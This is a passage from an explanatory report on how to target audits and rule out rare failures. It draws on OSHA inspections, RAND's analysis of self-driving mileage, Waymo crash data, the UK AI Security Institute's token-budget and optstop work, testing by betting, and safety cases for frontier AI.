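The Gujarat simulations compare officials' judgement with chance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates how much a regulator could improve on its existing practice. It studies the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces for hazards. OSHA ran a programme that singled out dangerous workplaces and then assigned some of the inspections at random, and the study uses this random assignment to measure the effect of an inspection. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

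They then used machine learning to predict which workplaces would have benefited most from an inspection. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where it expected an inspection to prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces where it expected the most injuries to occur would have worked nearly as well.

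The two rules can differ because a workplace may have many injuries that no inspector could prevent. Predicting the effect of a visit requires an experiment, but predicting injuries requires only past records. The simpler rule did almost as well, which is useful for regulators that have never run an experiment. These gains are estimates of what would have happened under other rules, and OSHA has not tested the rules in the field.

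Past records can also mislead inspectors. An undated post from the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, argues that when OSHA targets workplaces by injury rate alone, it visits many firms that turn out to comply fully and misses those that under-report injuries or have hazards that have not hurt anyone yet. The post proposes looking for other signs of trouble, such as financial distress or violations of unrelated rules.

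### From factories to AI systems

An AI auditor can rank its checks as a pollution inspector ranks plants. For a new version of the coding agent described earlier, the auditor could start with the faults found in earlier versions, the files and tools the agent can reach, and user complaints. If an earlier version leaked keys, a test for leaked keys belongs near the top. The Gujarat results suggest that even weak evidence like this is worth using, and that adding randomly chosen tests to a well-chosen set may find little.

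That warning applies only where the existing tests are well chosen. The value of extra checks falls steeply in the table because the regulator knows which plants to visit first. If the regulator could not tell the six plants apart, each visit would be worth about $11,700 on average, and all six would be worth making. Auditors of a new AI model may be in a similar position, because the model may have abilities that no earlier model had, and they may have no record to guide their choice of tests. The weak effect of doubling inspections in Gujarat is therefore poor evidence that doubling the tests on an unfamiliar AI model would achieve little.

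Where signals are missing, auditors can use automatic checks that use few resources to decide what to examine in depth. Keeping some checks random also makes sense, even when a ranking exists. OSHA's random inspections made it possible to measure what inspections achieved and to look for a better rule. Random checks also guard against manipulation, since a developer that knows reported incidents attract auditors has a reason to report fewer of them.

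The auditor experiment is relevant wherever developers choose and pay their own evaluators. Rechecking is often practical for AI, because a second team can run the same test on the same version of a model if the developer keeps that version and gives the team access. This would expose an evaluator who invented results or made them look better than they were, but not a fault that the test cannot detect.

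Pollution is also easier to audit than AI behaviour, which limits the comparison. The law sets a limit for each pollutant, and instruments can measure whether a plant exceeds it. A plant stays in place for years, so officials can get to know it and can usually inspect it next year if they miss it this year. Developers replace their models much more often, and a single serious fault in a model could do more harm than all the other faults combined.

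No one could repeat the inspection experiment on frontier AI developers, because there are too few of them. Even with 960 plants, the researchers could not rule out that doubling inspections had no effect on compliance. A regulator could instead check a random sample of the developers' individual claims, which would also let it measure how often an extra check finds an error. It would learn which checks find mistakes, but not how much harm they prevent.

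## Self-driving cars: how much testing it takes to rule out a rare failure

An AI system that passes every test in an audit may still have a fault that was too rare to appear. The number of tests it passes limits how common such a fault can be. Engineers have worked through this arithmetic in detail for self-driving cars, because the worst failure, a death, happens only about once in every 100 million miles of American driving.

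### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

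If a coding agent completes 1,000 test sessions without deleting a database, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. This means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 1,000 sessions would be free of deletions. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%.

The 3 in the 3/n limit comes from choosing 95% confidence. It rises to 4.6 at 99% confidence and falls to 0.7 at 50%, which carmakers sometimes accept for components. Failures during the test also raise the limit. At 95% confidence, it is about 4.7/n after one failure in n trials and 6.3/n after two.

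The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent. If the 1,000 sessions are near-copies of ten tasks, the auditor effectively has about ten trials, and the limit is 26%. If the developer then updates the agent, the old sessions are evidence about the previous version.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars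 would need six weeks, but that would mean putting 10,000 unproven cars on the road.

Cars that are safer than human drivers can still fail this test. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one has only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet with a rate 80% below has a 55% chance. A realistic test must allow for some deaths, which makes it much longer. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's estimates, all at 95% confidence.

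| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if the cars are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If H is the human rate per mile and A is the improvement, the required mileage is roughly

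n = 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H).

Because A is squared, proving a small improvement takes a very large number of miles. For cars that are 5% safer than human drivers, the required distance is 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the fleet of 100. Kalra and Paddock regard even these numbers as optimistic because they are calculated with a fixed human death rate, although the rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

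Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, made the same argument about software in 1993. They held that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours of running without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand.

Testers can sometimes run fewer trials by deciding when to stop as results come in, but that doesn't shorten the failure-free run needed for a given level of confidence. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend adding other evidence, such as simulations and pilot studies, and adopting regulations that change as the evidence accumulates. Developers can assemble this evidence in a safety case.

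### What Waymo's mileage supports

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is very close to RAND's minimum. Waymo drove those miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes the human rate from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them go unreported to police. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

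| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
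| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and its totals of crashes avoided. The ranges come from an exact Poisson calculation, the standard method for counts of rare events. The calculation assumes the human benchmark has no error, so the ranges cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

These numbers are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets. The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, and Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not get a police report. But even ten additional serious-injury crashes would still leave a reduction of 78%.

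Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in those cities, but it has not driven far enough in Atlanta to show that it is safer than human drivers there. By the rule of three, its 67 million miles in Los Angeles put its rate below 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Austin the limit is 0.14, just under the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta, where it drove 8.6 million miles, the limit is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving that distance without a serious crash.

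Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles to compare them. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so it is adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would need more than 50 years to reach the 11 billion miles that would probably reveal a 20% improvement. But if Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of a statistically clear result, and Waymo would reach that total in about a year and a half.

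A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, gives some independent support to the company's figures. It examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, but Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

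The result also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. Goodall (2021) notes that national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that merely matches the average is safer than a drunk driver but less safe than a sober one. Infobae cites critics who add that human drivers often use old cars, and that the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as the benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars. This answers much of the objection about old cars, though Waymo took part in the study. The objection about drunk drivers remains, because nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

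Empty cars probably explain little of the difference in injury crashes. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, which could reduce injuries because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which they inflated fell by the same 82%.

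The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. It also pools every version of the software, so it cannot show that the latest version is as safe as earlier ones were on average. Waymo relies on its safety case, not the crash data, to claim that a new version is safe enough to release.

### The cost of waiting

If testing before release cannot settle whether a car is safe, regulators have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Waiting for more evidence can lead to more deaths, because people keep driving themselves in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, estimates how many more by comparing a policy that allows self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with one that waits until they are nearly perfect.

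RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares an early release of self-driving cars with a late one. In the early scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020 at 10% safer than human drivers, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the late scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when the cars are almost perfect. Adoption is then faster, reaching 80% of driving in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

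Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most. However, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model does not predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve. The user supplies those inputs, along with the growth in traffic, the safety of ordinary cars and whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have. How much the agreement among the scenarios shows therefore depends on the range of inputs the researchers chose.

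One of those inputs now looks doubtful. The case for early release rests partly on the assumption that widespread use makes the cars safer sooner, because they improve by driving. Waymo reached its 82% reduction in injury crashes with a fleet of about 4,000 vehicles, without selling cars to the public. A cautious start may therefore slow learning less than the model assumes. But once the cars are that safe, each further year of delay leads to more preventable injuries, because human drivers have many more injury crashes over the same distance.

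The trade-off also depends on how likely the car is to be worse than people expect. Suppose a new model would do 1% of American driving in its first year. With human drivers, that driving would lead to about 370 of the country's roughly 37,000 annual road deaths. If the car is 10% safer than human drivers, it prevents 37 deaths, and if it is 50% more dangerous, it causes 185 more. Either a year of testing before release or a year on the road would reveal which is true, since 1% of American driving is about 30 billion miles. Counting only deaths in that year, immediate release is better if the chance that the car is more dangerous is below one in six.

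A smaller release makes starting easier to justify. With 0.1% of American driving, a fleet that is 50% more dangerous would cause about 18 extra deaths in a year instead of 185. It would still cover about 3 billion miles, which is enough to detect a difference that large, though not a 10% improvement.

Kalra also said that if the cars are released early, a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. She said the right policy is probably somewhere between the two scenarios. RAND discloses that her husband was president of the self-driving company Nuro at the time, and says that neither he nor his companies influenced the report.

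### Risks that pedestrians did not choose

The number of lives saved does not show who is at risk. Passengers choose to ride in a self-driving car, and the company earns a fare, but pedestrians have not agreed to the risk. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller argue that supporters of self-driving cars tend to focus on the people inside, sometimes ignoring pedestrians, cyclists and others outside. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) argues more broadly that people have learned to treat any fall in deaths as an automatic gain, even though many people still die.

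*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a thought experiment in which self-driving cars replace all human drivers and annual road deaths in the United States drop from 40,000 to 10,000. But every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would call those cars safe enough, even though they save 30,000 lives a year.

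Pedestrians did not consent to the risk from human drivers either, so a car that makes crossing the street safer seems to wrong them less than human drivers do. Waymo's cars appear to do this, since its figures show a larger reduction in pedestrian injuries than in injuries overall. The objection is stronger against a car that protects its passengers at the expense of people outside, or one whose safety nobody has measured separately for each group. Both problems could go unnoticed in RAND's totals.

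Measuring safety separately for each group of road users requires more miles. About one in six people killed on American roads is a pedestrian, so a fleet would have to drive about 1.6 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that it is no deadlier to them than human drivers. A company that cares mainly about its customers has little reason to pay for that evidence. Regulators can require the company to publish results for people outside the car and limit the size of its fleet until the results are clear.

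### Rare behaviour in language models

A language model can be tested much faster than a car, but the public also uses it far more often. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts and gets no dangerous reply. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.03%. If users then send 100 million prompts a day, the clean test is still consistent with as many as 30,000 dangerous replies a day. To bring that limit down to one a day, the developer would need 300 million clean prompts. These would cost $3 million at one cent each, with a program grading the replies, or $300 million at a dollar each, with human graders.

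Jones and others (2025) try to avoid such enormous tests by extrapolating from small samples to rare behaviours at deployment scale. Unlike a car, a language model calculates a probability for each word it might produce next, so a developer with access to those probabilities can work out how likely a particular dangerous reply is, even if the model never gives it during the test. Some prompts make the reply much more likely than others, and the highest probability found usually rises as more prompts are sampled.

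Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing the reply, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10 million prompts would produce the reply about once in every 100 attempts. The developer would then have learned about a serious risk by testing a thousandth as many prompts as the system would receive in use.

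The forecast depends on the pattern continuing, which the small sample cannot confirm. The test prompts must also resemble what users will send, but people trying to misuse the model will deliberately search for unusual prompts. Developers can partly check the method by using 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 100,000, then running the larger test. A good match would justify more confidence in forecasting the next step up in scale, but it would be weaker evidence for a forecast about billions of prompts.

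Rarity causes a related problem when auditors check whether a model knows how reliable it is. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% confident. Calibration error is the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, derives a limit on how precisely anyone can measure this gap from a fixed set of test questions. Leaving aside constants and a logarithmic term, the limit is

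(L × ε / m)^(1/3),

where ε is the model's error rate, m is the number of questions with known answers, and L describes how sharply the gap can change as the stated confidence changes.

For a model that gets 15% of answers wrong on MMLU, a standard test with 14,042 questions, the limit is about 2.2 percentage points when L is 1. Halving that limit would take eight times as many questions. If the error rate fell to 1.5%, the limit would drop to about 1 point, but that would be two-thirds of the error rate instead of a seventh. Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit, which is true when the limit is measured relative to the error rate. An auditor with fewer than about 1/ε questions may not see a single error, and so has almost no evidence for judging the model's confidence.

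Wang also proves that without known answers, no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration error, even if it uses another language model as a judge. This is a worst-case result, so judges may still do well in ordinary cases. The experiments also need checking, because Wang reports that 89% of 14 comparisons showed no significant link between a model's confidence and its calibration gap, and 89% of 14 is not a whole number. More importantly, the theorems concern calibration rather than danger, and a perfectly calibrated model could still help a user write malware.

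## The UK AI Security Institute: deciding when to stop a test

A developer can try millions of prompts on a chatbot if each one costs a cent, but can't test an AI agent that many times because an agent may work on a single task for hours. Evaluators can save money by cutting each attempt short or by making fewer attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has studied both. It found that evaluators can miss much of what an agent can do if they cut attempts short. It also tried a tool that reduces the number of attempts, and scores were almost unchanged in the first trial.

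### What it costs to test an agent

An evaluation gives the agent a set of tasks, such as repairing a program or breaking into a simulated network. The agent attempts each task several times, since it may fail once and succeed the next time. The evaluator also sets a token budget, which caps how much text the agent can read and write in one attempt, or run. A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token. For one agent, the cost is

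tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token.

For example, 100 tasks with five runs each, at 10 million tokens a run and $2 per million tokens, would cost $10,000. Raising the token budget to 50 million would bring the cost to $50,000, and comparing four agents at that budget would cost $200,000.

The measured cost of testing AI agents varies widely. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The average was less than $2 a run, but the most expensive model cost 150 times as much per input token as the cheapest. Running GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, once with a leading model can cost $2,829, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's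 benchmarks at roughly $800.

The $40,000 paid for only one run of each task. Eight runs of each would have cost about $320,000. Repeating a test can change the conclusion. On one customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. The leaderboard has since grown to 29,923 runs, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, benchmark and supporting software remain untested because of the expense.

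Evaluators can shrink tests made up of simple questions enough to cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. A ranking is also of limited use to an auditor, who needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous, even if every other model can do it too.

Outside testers are short of time as well as money. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributed these problems to developers granting access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. The polluting plants in Gujarat had similar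 power over the auditors they hired.

Even a government institute can lose access to models. AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later that month, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. In October, a British minister said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

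### What a small token budget hides

An evaluator under this pressure may be tempted to set a low token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much that matters. It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, five of them with 10 to 1,000 times the usual budget. The agents ran each task five times under each set of conditions. They could submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they were told whether each answer was correct. The table combines these conditions with the results in AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

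| Benchmark | Tasks | Largest budget (tokens per run) | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 86 and 100 | 10m and 30m | Scores about 25% higher at 10m than at 1m |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 100 | 5m | Scores about 22% higher at 5m than at 1m |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 10m | Scores kept rising beyond the usual budget |
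| HealthBench (medicine) | 100 | 10m | No gain beyond the usual budget |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 71 | 50m | About 8% of tasks solved only with 10m or more |
| The Last Ones (a long simulated attack) | 1 | 100m | No model finished with less than 30m |

The effect is largest for long tasks. AISI estimates that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens per run, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

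More computing doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher setting for reasoning effort, which makes a model write out more of its working, lowered accuracy in most of their runs. AISI finds the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. Hacking provides this feedback, so a low computing budget is especially risky in tests for dangerous hacking ability.

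Suppose an auditor has a billion tokens to find out whether an agent can break into a simulated network. The agent needs 30 million tokens to break in, and it succeeds in one out of five runs at least that long. If the auditor makes 100 runs of 10 million tokens, all of them will fail. By the rule of three, this puts an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, but only for runs of that length. If the auditor instead makes 20 runs of 50 million tokens, there is a 99% chance that at least one will succeed. Both tests use the same number of tokens, but the first has no chance of detecting the ability, and adding more short runs would not change that.

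Even if few criminals could afford such long runs today, falling prices would soon put them within reach of more. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. At that rate, an attack that costs $500 in tokens today would cost between $0.56 and $56 a year later. Cottier thinks thorough evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year, but without it, society may have little warning before a dangerous ability becomes cheap.

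AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the budget at which a model's abilities stop rising. It is also working on ways to predict the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones.

### How optstop decides

The other way to save money is to make fewer runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) introduces optstop, a free AISI tool that ends a test early once the results are clear enough. An evaluator might plan to run 200 tasks ten times each, but some tasks give the same result every time, so repeating them ten times adds little information.

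As results arrive, optstop first calculates a credible interval for the agent's success rate on each task. If the statistical model is right, this range contains the true success rate with a stated probability, 97% by default. If the agent has passed a task on every attempt so far, the interval narrows quickly, and optstop cancels the remaining repetitions of that task.

For each group of tasks, such as one model's attempts at one benchmark, optstop then calculates an interval across the whole group. It uses a hierarchical model, which treats the tasks as different but related. If a task has only two results, the hierarchical model pulls its estimate towards the group average. If a task has ten, the estimate depends more on the task's own results. This lets optstop combine tasks that it has run different numbers of times. Once the group's interval is narrow enough, optstop cancels all the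 remaining runs in the group, including those for tasks it has never tried.

Under the precision rule, optstop stops when the interval is narrower than a set width, typically five percentage points, or about 2.5 points either side of the estimate. Groups with scores near 0% or 100% usually reach that width sooner than groups with scores near 50%, where results vary most.

The stabilisation rule is for groups that may never reach that width at reasonable cost. optstop fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops if the line is almost flat, because further runs would add little precision. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

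When a model rarely succeeds, a string of early failures can be mistaken for a precise estimate of zero. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 30% chance of failing 120 times in a row. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before applying the precision rule, so the actual width has to be less than one point. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

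The evaluator has to put the tasks in random order. If the easy ones came first, optstop could stop before it reached the hard ones and report a score that was too high.

### What the trial showed

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, marks out of ten, and a continuous scale) with low, medium and high performance. Each test had about 2,000 planned runs. Pilditch carried out all of them and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so the early and full results came from the same data.

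optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, with an average of 81%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. The savings were largest for continuous scores, because each result carries more information than a pass or a fail.

These results came from public benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, not from agents working on long tasks. The savings also depend on how many runs were originally planned. The pass-or-fail tests stopped after roughly 320 to 820 runs, but McFadyen and colleagues made at most 500 runs for each agent, benchmark and set of conditions, so a test of that size might end before optstop could stop it. AISI's *Optimal stopping* argues that when each run is long and expensive, cutting even a few saves a lot.

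In the setting with the largest saving, optstop stopped after 54 runs, each on a different task, leaving 146 tasks untested. That hardly matters for an average over similar writing tasks, but an auditor looking for a dangerous ability might care most about one of the untested tasks.

The safeguard for rare successes played no part in this trial, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with an actual success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the actual rate. With it, optstop continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. But Pilditch had set the safeguard to start when the estimated rate was below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so with an early estimate of 2.7%, the safeguard might not have started under default settings.

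The safeguard also applies only to low scores. Suppose an auditor counts a run as a success when a coding agent keeps the user's API keys secret. An agent that leaks them once in 500 runs scores 99.8%, and optstop is likely to stop early. The auditor should instead count a leak as a success, so that the score is low and the safeguard protects against missing the leak.

The evidence for the stabilisation rule is weaker. Pilditch tested it on artificial data with a setting 100 times looser than the default, and reports that its exact behaviour at the default has not been measured. The intervals may also be too narrow. In one simulation of pass-or-fail scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

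### Betting that a model will fail

An evaluator who measures average performance can miss a group of tasks on which the model does badly. Auditors often look for such groups by following up suspicious results, using each result to choose the next test. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid for this kind of search. If an auditor checks the result after every observation and can stop at any time, an ordinary test will eventually report a fault even if the model has none.

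*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem with a method called testing by betting. Suppose an agent should get at least 80% of tasks right in every sizeable group. An auditor suspects that it does worse on one group and starts with an imaginary $1. Before each test, the auditor bets on a failure, at odds that would be fair if the agent's success rate were exactly 80%. In one such bet, a failure multiplies the auditor's money by 2.5 and a success multiplies it by 0.625.

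If the agent meets the standard everywhere, the auditor can't expect to make money, however it chooses the groups or the moment to stop. Its chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore report a fault whenever it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Seven failures in 14 tests would be enough, turning $1 into about $23.

A second bet, on the agent's successes, determines whether the agent passes. The auditor commits to a minimum number of tests in advance and places this bet only after running that many. Zhou and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reliably pass an agent any earlier, though an audit can still find a fault quickly.

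In the experiments, an auditor that already knew where the fault was could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. Auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed faulty systems. Those passes were statistically correct, because a pass means only that the auditor's search didn't find a failing group. A pass shows that the whole system is sound only if the search would have found any failing group that existed.

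Zhou and colleagues also tested a system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as their housing, from medical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The standard was 83%, so a precise estimate of the average would have suggested the system was good enough. The betting method found a failure because its auditor learned to test the weak categories more often. Using optstop could also have revealed the problem, but only if someone had treated each category as a separate group.

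In these experiments, a failing group had to make up at least 5% of all cases, so a fault in one request out of a million would not count. The method in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) also lets the evaluator choose questions as the test proceeds, using the results of earlier models, but it is designed to measure a model's performance on a fixed set of questions with fewer queries.

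### When a precise estimate isn't enough

Neither stopping rule includes the cost of a mistake. By default, optstop's five points and the auditor's $20 stay the same whether an error would cost $1,000 or $1bn. Under the coverage rule, auditors should buy more evidence only if they expect it to prevent more harm than it costs. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies the same principle to people who search documents, such as patent examiners. They should certainly stop when even perfect information would be worth less than the cost of reading the next document.

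Suppose a developer tests whether its coding agent can carry out an attack. The agent succeeds in nine of 300 runs, or 3%, and the 97% credible interval runs from about 1.3% to 5.6%. The interval is less than five percentage points wide, so optstop ends the test. The developer can release the agent as it is, or first add a safeguard that costs $3m and blocks the attack. Without the safeguard, each percentage point in the attack's success rate adds $1m of expected harm. For simplicity, suppose the true rate is either 2% or 4%, with equal probability.

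| True success rate | Loss without the safeguard | Loss with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2m | $3m |
| 4% | $4m | $3m |

Either choice costs $3m on average, so the precise estimate doesn't help the developer choose between them. If the developer knew the true rate, it would add the safeguard only at 4%, and its average loss would be $2.5m. Knowing the true rate is therefore worth $500,000. Another 1,000 runs would produce about 20 successes if the rate is 2% and about 40 if it is 4%, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. Allowing for occasional mistakes, those runs are worth about $470,000. At $50 each, they cost $50,000, so the developer should keep testing.

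With optstop, a test can also continue after the right decision is clear. Suppose the agent instead succeeds in 18 of the first 40 runs. The interval is then more than 30 percentage points wide, so optstop would continue, perhaps to about 800 runs. But every plausible rate is far above 3%, so the developer should add the safeguard, and spending $38,000 on the remaining runs wouldn't change that. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) cautions, however, that judging tests one at a time can end testing too early, because some results are worth their cost only in combination.

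Pilditch advises evaluators to choose an interval width that suits their purpose. In this example, though, the width matters less than whether the interval contains 3%, the rate at which the safeguard breaks even. An evaluator could measure the rate with optstop and then check this before ending the test.

The break-even rate also depends on whose losses count. If the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, releasing the agent without the safeguard costs it $200,000 or $400,000, far less than the $3m safeguard. It would skip the safeguard in either case, so the 1,000 extra runs are worth nothing to it. They are still worth about $470,000 to society if someone can make the developer act on the result.

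## Safety cases: justifying the risks that were not tested

Some risks remain untested whichever stopping rule an evaluator uses. A developer that releases the system anyway can use a safety case to justify leaving them untested. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. The aviation, railway and offshore industries also use it. Because no practical number of tests can rule out a rare failure, a safety case usually needs other evidence too, such as expert opinion or a plan for monitoring the system after release.

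### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a draft safety case about hacking risks that a developer could complete for a new model. It starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the developer divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. One of the narrowest might be that the model scored no higher than a trainee security specialist on a set of hacking tasks, with the scores as evidence.

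Arguments connect the narrow claims to the broad one. A developer might argue that the model is safe because none of the attacks on a list poses a serious danger, but this argument works only if the list is complete. The developer might also argue that the model can't find weaknesses in real systems because it failed to find them in a test, but that inference is sound only if the test resembles real conditions. Goemans and colleagues include each of these conditions in the case as a separate claim, so readers can see what the argument depends on.

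A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence offered for it. For example, evaluators might have picked tasks that the model does badly, because the developer wanted to release the model. The developer could respond by asking outsiders to check the choice of tasks.

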